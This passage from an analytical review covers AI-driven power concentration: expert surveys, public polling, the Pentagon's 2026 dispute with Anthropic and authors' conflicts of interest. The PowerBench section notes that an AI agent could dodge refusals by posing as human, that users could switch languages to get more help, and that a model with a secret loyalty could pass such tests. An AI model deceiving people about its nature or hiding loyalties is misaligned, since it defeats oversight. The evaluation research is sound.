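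A ranking can still help if people use it to ask who would gain from each safeguard. Hadshar favours measures that restrain several actors at once, such as training government AI to follow the law, so that it would refuse an illegal order from a president or its maker. She also wants legislators, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI. These measures still aren't perfectly neutral, because a president with a loyal legislature could change the law, and tools that help citizens organise could also help plotters.

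Sometimes a choice may be unavoidable. Asked whether to trust companies or the government more, Hadshar said she didn't think there was a robust answer. She said people who would rather have Google than the US government as world dictator expect Google to be more competent, while those who prefer the government cite representation and stronger checks on its power.

### The positions that structures favour

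Structural accounts name no villain, but they still distinguish between roles. Drago and Laine expect control of AI to end up with the companies that build it, the states where those companies are based, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. This implies a ranking of roles, with much the same organisations at the top that other authors fear. Kulveit and colleagues observe that controllable AI officials won't build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Such officials would appeal most to governments that value control above all else, which is a reason to expect autocracies to automate eagerly.

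Drago and Laine think the advantage of today's rich will be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, citing England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If AI has a similar effect, current wealth is a poor guide to future power, and a ranking of today's owners could go out of date quickly.

Attempts in 2026 to map the problem have drawn on the sociologist Michael Mann, who divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Each kind can turn into the others, but they tend to lead to political power, because money, weapons and influence over beliefs all help people control the state. The state can also redistribute what the other kinds of power concentrate, so it is the most important institution to defend. On this view, who controls the government matters much more than which companies profit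 from AI. It hardly matters to workers whether the profits go to model makers, chip makers or the businesses that use AI, because the owners of capital gain in every case.

Defenders of the structural view can reply that replacing a dangerous leader leaves the incentives in place. Suppose a cautious chief executive takes over from a reckless one and keeps human staff while rivals automate. Her company will lose money, and the board will probably replace her too. A minister who refuses to automate the army faces the same problem if a hostile neighbour automates its own.

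This reply works only while competition is close. A company far ahead of its rivals is free to be slow, careful or generous, so it matters a lot who runs it. A dictator with no serious foreign rival has the same freedom. Rankings of actors are therefore most useful if someone gains a large lead, for example through an intelligence explosion, and structural accounts if several companies and countries stay level. Drago and Laine expect the conditions that fit their structural theory, with AI advancing gradually and several powers sharing it. Hadshar likewise thinks that economic and epistemic forces matter more the slower progress is.

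Even under close competition, particular people help make the rules. A tax on automation or a treaty on military AI would change the incentives for everyone, and the leaders who block such measures are responsible for the pressure that others face. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite AI companies that resist regulation to protect their profits.

### Markets, elections and wide access to AI

Drago and Laine argue that businesses could keep making money even if most people became poor, by selling to one another, to governments and to the very rich. A café chain would close when its customers lost their wages, but a landlord or an energy company could make more than ever by supplying data centres. This argument is coherent, but it depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work. Until then, Hadshar thinks manual workers might become more valuable, because AI would have automated office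 work first. They could use their temporary bargaining power to demand lasting protections.

Elections are a stronger safeguard. Qureshi pointed out that retired and unemployed people keep their votes in wealthy democracies and that governments still broadly represent their interests, which counts against the idea that states serve only productive people. But most people in these societies expect to work and then retire, so workers have their own reasons to defend pensions. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if hardly any of them worked. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote, but she fears that it will stop affecting the decisions that matter. She also doubts that today's elites will prevent this, even though many of them would lose influence, because wars and unemployment may distract them or the winners may pay them off.

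Wide access to AI would help with some of the problem. 80,000 Hours suggests that strong commercial competition could give consumers ever smarter models, and that AI could make direct democracy easier by combining many people's preferences. Good public models would also make it harder for a company or government to mislead everyone. But someone with one good model still commands far less labour than a company running ten million copies of it. And if AI can do every job, giving everyone access to it doesn't restore workers' power to resist by striking.

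*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who were losing their jobs and influence might elect governments that restricted AI, or block new data centres, well before machines could replace the police. A government facing such resistance would have to choose between slowing automation and suppressing its own citizens, and it would then matter very much who was in charge.

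## Expert surveys and tests of AI models

Nearly every judgement so far about who might misuse AI to take power comes from one author or a small team. Surveys collect the opinions of many more people. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI models will help users who want more power. These tests measure how the models behave, but they are little help in predicting who will try to seize a state.

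### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Many worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies.

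Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and 80 rated "power centralization", which the study defines as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, leading to greater inequality. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "authoritarian lock-in".

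On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were (95% confidence interval: 12% to 25%). Its average severity was the fourth highest, at 3.47 out of 5, but the top three risks all scored 3.49, so the order among these four means very little. The chance fell to 11% in a scenario where governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

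The experts' 18% over five years and Davidson's 10% over 30 years for a coup in the United States measure different things, because the experts' category includes inequality and market concentration. Several of the comments on it that Saeri and colleagues published are about companies. One expert noted that the ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500 share index. Another feared that large companies would use their control of compute to force new AI labs out of the market.

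A loss of $100 billion is also a low threshold compared with a permanent dictatorship. An expert commenting on unemployment pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would meet it. The researchers acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 18% therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance that someone seizes power.

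The estimate may also be too high for what it measures. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. A simpler question avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked every expert, whatever their specialism, to choose up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Experts seem more worried about power centralisation than about most other risks, though about three-quarters of them left it out of their top three.

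### Who is responsible and who is exposed

Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable seven types of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each type is for addressing it. They didn't ask which actor is most likely to misuse AI for power, so their study doesn't rank actors by that likelihood.

For nearly every risk, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5. The experts considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They rated companies that supply compute, cloud services and data the least vulnerable, usually at 2.

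Each responsibility score combines whether an actor ought to deal with a risk, whether it can, and how much it contributes to the harm. Only the last of these resembles what a threat ranking measures, so the scores should not be read as a ranking of likely misusers, even though AI companies and governments top both the scores and most of the published rankings. A government could score 5 because it concentrates power or because nobody else can prevent companies from doing so.

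The categories are also too broad to settle the disputes between authors. The White House, the CCP's regulators and a technical standards body would all count as governance actors. The armed forces appear only as part of a sector that AI might harm. The Council on Foreign Relations survey came a little closer to ranking actors, but its result on frontier labs leaves out states and is about having power rather than misusing it.

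### Whom the public distrusts

Pollsters have asked ordinary people to compare companies with governments more directly. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered US voters. In it, 52% said Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's future and 47% said big government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. The margin of error is three points for each share and roughly twice that for the gap between them, so Big Tech's lead could be due to chance, but the change since 2019 is much too large to be. The question covered technology companies in general and did not include foreign governments as an option.

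Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. The figures were 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it had little reason to exaggerate the public's low trust in AI companies.

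A February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center seems to show the reverse. It found that 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The wording probably explains some of the difference, because people can think a government is incompetent without fearing that it will abuse AI.

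Party loyalty also affects distrust of the government. Between 2024 and 2026, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share of Republicans who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats who did rose from 54% to 74%. These polls partly measure distrust of whoever is running the government, so the order could change again after the next election.

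A 2026 CBS News poll asked Americans about motives, which most rankings have to infer. Large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI partly to increase the companies' own power. Two-thirds also doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

The best evidence from outside the United States is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

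| Whom people were asked about | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| The European Union | 53% | 34% |
| The United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These figures are medians, and answers varied widely by country. Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, but only 22% of Greeks did. The medians support Amodei's order more than Beijing's, since more people distrust China than the United States. They also support the scholars who worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, because people generally trust both superpowers less than their own government. But trusting a country to regulate AI well is different from believing it won't use AI to dominate others.

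The public can also be wrong about who has the means to misuse AI. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). American models were ahead at the time, and American companies had far more compute. If people fear China because they think it leads in AI, their fear is weak evidence for ranking the CCP first.

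### PowerBench

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. It tests 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The 576 basic requests range from personal disputes to government and diplomacy, and the party that stands to lose power can be one person, a group or a whole society. For example, a user might want a promotion that would displace a superior, or a licence that a competitor holds. None of the basic requests involves illegal means. The study also includes 192 control requests that shift no power but that models tend to refuse, such as explaining how a type of scam works.

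Another AI model judged the answers and counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no significant help. On a sample of 60 answers, the model agreed with the majority of human judges 88% of the time.

| Type of request | What the user wants | Refusals | Odds of refusal when an AI agent asks, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% | 2.0 times |
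| Disempowerment | To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% | 2.2 times |
| Power grabbing | To take power from someone else | 23.6% | 2.1 times |
| Control | Something that shifts no power | 20.3% | 1.4 times |

Excluding the controls, all 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. Refusals of power grabs rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society, so models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests targeting a society. But a lawful request to take power from a society is very different from a request to plan a coup, and a model that refused to help anyone compete for power could not help a candidate in an ordinary election.

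Models were also somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already powerful. The odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step from newcomer to established to dominant, although the effect was clear only when the researchers pooled all three types of power-shifting request. This is mildly reassuring, since most rankings put people who already have power at the top.

### Nationality, language and AI agents

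To test for national bias, Martorell and colleagues told each model the nationalities of the user and the target, then swapped them. Models were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. For power grabs, the odds of refusal were about 16% lower when the American was the target than when the American was the user. But models slightly favoured Americans who sought power without taking it from anyone else. They showed no overall bias for or against China, though they were more reluctant to help Chinese users take power from people in allied or neutral countries than to help people in those countries take power from Chinese targets.

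These biases are small. When the researchers compared the United States and its allies with China and its allies, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The American and Chinese models were also biased in the same direction. This is evidence against the fear that each country's models will help its own citizens dominate everyone else, though a model can still spread its government's view of the world, as the Ugandan chatbot did.

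Language made little difference on average. For any type of request, average refusal rates in eight languages differed by at most five points. Language made much more difference within individual models, but its effect differed from model to model. A user who learned which languages a particular model refused less often could get more help by switching to them.

The largest consistent bias was against AI agents. Models had about twice the odds of refusing power-shifting requests when users described themselves as AI agents, and the bias was stronger in more capable models. An AI agent could avoid it by pretending to be human. This bias is more relevant to AI takeover than to rankings of people, unless a person uses agents to make the requests.

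Martorell and colleagues tested only the first answer to each request and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, turning reasoning on reduced refusals, so ordinary users may get more help than the models gave in these tests.

A bigger limitation for ranking threats is that refusals mainly restrain people who depend on somebody else's model. An official or a small company might have to accept a refusal, but a chief executive with access to a version without safeguards would not. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass this test easily. Even perfect scores on PowerBench would therefore do little to rule out the coups that worry Forethought's researchers most.

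### How models judge authoritarian leaders in Mandarin

A model could also help the powerful by making people think better of them. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. The questions, taken from opinion surveys, included whether the model approved of the leader and whether the leader could get things done. The researchers converted the answers into a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

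Every model gave authoritarian leaders a higher average score in Mandarin than in English. Across the eight models, the average rose from −0.07 to 0.10. But the average for democratic leaders also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21, and every model still scored them higher than authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. Much of the change therefore comes from the models rating leaders in general more favourably. The gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders shrank by about a third, from 0.17 to 0.11.

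The researchers also asked a less political question, for role models of 222 nationalities, and got a similar result. About 36% of the political figures the models named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. One model's list included Bashar al-Assad, the former Syrian dictator.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin answers may reflect state-aligned training text or effects of translation, but their experiment can't separate the two. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) also found that language affects answers. All 11 models, including those built outside China, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. Neither study shows that these answers change people's opinions.

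Although models speak well of autocrats in Mandarin, this doesn't seem to make them more willing to help Mandarin speakers take power. In PowerBench, refusal rates in Chinese didn't differ significantly from the average across languages. The comparison is imperfect because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. If the bias persists, it would most help rulers who already control what their citizens read and who want approval more than advice on taking power.

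## US government actions since 2025 as a test of the rankings

Many Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. Among writers on AI and power, Davidson cites DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and Stead and Hobbs cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If these events changed the rankings, texts by the same author from before and after them should differ.

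### Four changes in AI policy

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which credits America's lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs. According to a law firm's summary by Gilbert (2025), *Executive Order*, officials had to review existing policies and change or revoke any that held back innovation. The administration argues that lighter regulation keeps the country ahead and safe. These changes weakened a check on companies, gave the President no new control over AI, and probably left his officials knowing less about what the companies were building. They therefore make a corporate coup slightly easier, but not an executive one.

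DOGE has more to do with the President's own power. Trump's order creating it required agency heads to give its staff full access to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Lower courts blocked some of this access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. DOGE also used AI for work that officials used to do. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer had a language model read the beginning of each contract and flag those the department could cancel. The administration said DOGE needed the data to find waste and fraud and to modernise old software. Those are ordinary aims, but a leader who wanted to enforce neglected laws only against his opponents would also start by gathering the government's data in one place. The risk factors here are executive control of AI and weaker checks inside the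 civil service.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, promising faster permits for data centres and encouraging open-weight models. On the same day Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He argued that taxpayers shouldn't fund models that put ideology above accuracy, and the order doesn't cover sales to private customers. It still puts pressure on companies, because officials decide what counts as neutral and most developers sell much the same model to everyone. The plan's support for open models works against this pressure, since nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

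In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, creating a task force to sue states over them and telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The administration argued that 50 sets of rules would hurt companies, especially start-ups, and it exempted child safety from its proposal for a single national standard. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's SB 53 remained in force. That law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. Both provisions would help to expose a company head who was planning to take power, so an attack on such laws weakens a check on companies.

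The January and December orders therefore mostly helped companies avoid outside control, while DOGE and the procurement order gave the President more control over the government's data and suppliers. People who already feared company heads and people who already feared the President could both cite 2025 as confirmation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and at first nobody at the Pentagon treated these limits as a danger. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin describes these events in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn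 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses".

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he noted that one threat treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

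The government's main argument was that it, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military operates. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can hold elected leaders accountable for how they fight a war, but not a company's chief executive.

Officials also said they couldn't rely on Anthropic. One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. In May, the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026). Thayer defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds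 to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he rejects the idea that a supplier of critical AI should keep control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that its limits were only contractual. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation abroad.

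He wanted the limits partly because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a human. He also objected that the law on surveillance has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully wouldn't prevent that.

In late March, Lin temporarily blocked the ban with a preliminary injunction. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The government had since backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than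 any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract, telling him "we are very close here".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the law before Lin covers sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic could be a risk without meaning any harm, because it trains restrictions into Claude and some of them had already stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Lin had considered one such problem, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix it.

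The two courts conflict partly because they applied different laws, but they also disagree about free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement will have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also objects that the ruling treats openly stated licence terms as hostile acts.

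On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

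### What the dispute adds to the case against presidents and companies

The Pentagon has a strong case for refusing to buy Claude, because a military shouldn't have to use a product on terms it dislikes. Amodei agreed and offered to help it change suppliers. The case for banning the company everywhere else is much weaker. Officials could have only ended the contract, as Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar pointed out to the appeals court, but they chose a measure that would also scare other companies.

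All three risk factors appear in this dispute. The first is executive control of AI, because the Pentagon wanted to remove a supplier's limits on how it used AI. The clause covered only lawful uses, so this isn't singular loyalty. But officials would make the initial decision about what was lawful, and the limits they wanted to remove concerned surveillance of their own citizens and weapons that need no soldiers. Neither court found that anyone planned to use Claude in a coup or to spy on Trump's opponents. The dispute is therefore better evidence that the executive branch will fight for unrestricted AI than of how it would use that AI.

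The government's pressure on companies only partly worked. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the business. But Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the ban began. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Forethought's researchers recommend having several suppliers as a defence against secret loyalties, but it also meant that no single company could hold the government to its terms.

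The evidence that checks have weakened is more mixed. About a dozen agencies began dropping Claude within days of Trump's post, on instructions that Lin later found to be unlawful retaliation. This is a small example of officials carrying out an order without waiting for a court, though they would find it far easier to cancel software than to arrest opponents. The courts moved more slowly than the agencies but still limited what the President could do. Lin stepped in about a month after the ban. Her August ruling struck down the ban on contractors' unrelated business, a restriction that went well beyond anything Congress had authorised, and the appeals court left that decision in place.

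Michael's memorandum also contains a version of the argument against companies. He feared a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to what Forethought's researchers call a secret loyalty. There is no sign that Anthropic built one. But once the government concedes that Claude is no riskier than other models, the worry applies equally to OpenAI, Google and other companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Replacing a supplier that is open about its restrictions with one that has fewer does not address that worry.

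The dispute supports Amodei's decision to rank states above companies, because the government could cut Anthropic off from its largest public customer in an afternoon. But the government still needed Anthropic's products, even while calling the company a threat. By April officials were discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it. Relations stayed bad, and on 1 July Fortune reported that Anthropic's models were back online after a two-week standoff with the government.

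### Amodei's views before and after

Amodei offers the best comparison because he wrote about the subject both before and during Trump's second term. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mainly about the benefits of AI, but also discussed authoritarian governments that might use AI to make themselves almost impossible to overthrow. He wanted a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in AI, and had some hope that AI would then favour democracy everywhere. The table compares that essay with what he and his company wrote in 2026.

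| Date | Text | Foreign autocracies | Abuse by democratic governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | The main danger in world politics | Hopes that AI will strengthen democracy if democracies lead |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | CCP first | Second on the list |
| February 2026 | Statement on the Department of War | AI should help to defeat them | Refuses two uses |
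| May 2026 | Anthropic's paper about 2028 | CCP is the central threat | Not discussed |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | A coalition should contain them | A section on the balance between state and society |

The CCP stays first throughout. The 2024 essay had no ordered list, so it can't show whether democracies moved up, but Amodei grew more worried about them. By January 2026 he wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, but didn't name the democracies whose safeguards he thought were eroding.

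His clash with the Pentagon began before the January essay, so the essay can't be treated as a record of his views before the clash. Contract talks had begun the previous autumn, and by 4 December he and Michael were exchanging emails about the same two uses he later refused. The private argument may have shaped the essay, or he may have brought the same convictions to both. The government later made the essay part of the dispute by including it in the official record it submitted to defend the ban.

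The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants. A company that warns about abuse of AI at home may therefore also be making it easier. The article doesn't show that the officers use Claude for this, but the connection is a reason to examine Anthropic's sales as well as Amodei's writing.

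Anthropic's paper of May 2026 is the most important evidence against a shift in who the company fears most. It focuses on the CCP, even though it appeared less than three months after Trump's ban, when Anthropic had strong reason to think about abuse by the US government. The paper would have been an obvious place to show such a shift, but the absence of one is hard to interpret. Anthropic was suing the government while also working with it on Mythos Preview and asking it for tighter chip controls. This gave the company good reasons to write about an enemy it shares with Washington, whatever its leaders thought privately.

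Amodei returned to the subject of domestic power in his June essay, where it is one of five policy areas. *When Power Writes the Rules*, a post on the personal blog deepbitcheesebrew, lists some of his proposals, including closing loopholes in surveillance law and giving citizens AI legal help when the government acts against them. The post objects that these only prevent abuse, and that Amodei hardly discusses how AI produces power. That is too harsh, since he had earlier proposed limits on companies as well, but it does describe his emphasis. He treats the US government as legitimate but in need of limits, and the CCP as a power to contain.

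### The Council on Foreign Relations

National security writers are a harder test because they usually start from rivalry with other states. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, describes a contest between the United States and China. He writes that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15%. He also thinks the steadier relationship between China's ruling party and its companies is one of the country's advantages.

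But he also worries about power inside the United States. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in 2025. He writes that if the leading companies achieved superintelligence, they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons "to seize power". He also describes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate other American technology firms.

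Segal wants a predictable balance between the companies and the state because he thinks politicising the relationship would slow innovation and make foreign customers distrust American AI. He therefore treats government overreach mainly as a threat to the United States' lead over China, not as a step towards an executive coup. His article shows that the dispute had entered mainstream foreign policy writing by 2026. But without an earlier article to compare it with, it can't show whether his views changed, and he may have worried about company power for years.

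Other changes don't fit a simple explanation in which Trump's second term made everyone fear the White House. 80,000 Hours broadened its account beyond individual plotters to include economic and epistemic forces, although its author admitted that the milder framing was partly tactical. In the Fox News poll, more voters came to fear Big Tech than big government between 2019 and 2026.

### Other explanations for the change in emphasis

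AI progress could explain most of what changed in Amodei's writing. He thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Better AI makes every actor on his list more dangerous, but automation threatens democracies more, because autocracies have already purged or frightened many of the people who would refuse illegal orders. An author could therefore reasonably become more worried about the US government because of AI progress alone, without considering DOGE.

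The timing of other texts is another reason not to attribute too much to these events. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that chief executives might stage a coup against the US government. Forethought published its threat models in April 2025, before the procurement order, the December order and the ban on Anthropic, and many later writers borrowed its arguments. As the literature grows, there will be more warnings about presidents and company heads even if no author has changed their mind, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of a shift in opinion.

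Trump's supporters would prefer a political explanation. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and his AI adviser, David Sacks, accused it of spreading fear to influence regulators. Prior dislike of Trump surely affects what some authors notice. This explanation fits Amodei less well, because he had publicly backed the administration's AI policy in 2025 and kept asking for the same chip controls afterwards. As chief executive of a company with government contracts, he also has at least as much reason to understate his fears about a president as to exaggerate them.

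The briefs in the appeals case suggest that alarm about the ban, at least, was not limited to Trump's usual opponents. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and 149 former judges, but also retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Some of them were probably protecting their contracts or their freedom to criticise, and none had to say whether they considered the Secretary of War a greater threat than the CCP.

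## Whether authors' employers, funders and nationality predict their rankings

Some of Anthropic's supporters in court had contracts to protect, and critics suspect that people who publish rankings have interests to protect too. The business news site Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement" for his company. Aalborg University in Denmark asks students on an AI policy course whether Aschenbrenner's insider knowledge adds to or detracts from his credibility. These suspicions imply predictions that readers can check against what the authors published.

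### Three hypotheses

The employer hypothesis is that authors understate the threat from the organisation they work for. If so, authors who work for an AI company or a government should rank their employer near the bottom of the list of threats or leave it off. The hypothesis can't be tested on authors whose employers could never seize power, such as small research institutes.

The rival hypothesis is that authors rank a foreign competitor as the most likely to misuse AI. If it is right, American authors will name China and Chinese authors will name the United States, whatever evidence they use.

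The funder hypothesis is that donors' priorities shape which actors researchers study. If this is true, the actor an author names first will be one that the author's donors also worry about. Donors can have this effect without giving orders, by funding people who already agree with them.

### What the authors stand to gain

Amodei has the most obvious interest, since he runs one of the companies he ranks. Anthropic also had its Pentagon contract when his essay appeared. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses the company of exaggerating risks to get regulations that would mainly hurt open models. That charge fits Amodei's warnings about bioweapons better than his ranking, because none of the four actors on his list needs an open model. But putting the CCP first supports the case for chip controls, which hold back the Chinese companies that make the best open models.

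Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024 after raising security concerns. He then founded Situational Awareness LP, an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) lists the investors he has named, including Patrick and John Collison and Nat Friedman. In an interview in June 2024, the month his essays came out, Aschenbrenner described a sequence of trades starting with Nvidia, then other chip firms, power companies and natural gas. Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner's policy advice could raise the value of many of these investments.

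A race with China would need a lot of chips and electricity, so the fund gains if Washington takes the Chinese threat seriously. But the fund would gain just as much if Washington built data centres for any other reason. His investments therefore explain his enthusiasm for huge data centres better than they explain his fear of the CCP.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), had several interests between them. Hendrycks runs a nonprofit but also advises Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year and no equity, according to a profile for a conference in Singapore (SCAI, *Dan Hendrycks*, 2025). Fortune (2024) reported that he had also become an adviser to Wang's company, Scale AI, for $12 a year, and that the appointment might help Scale strengthen its ties to Donald Trump's incoming administration. The pay is too small to influence anyone, so any bias would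 have to come from his relationships, such as his closeness to Musk.

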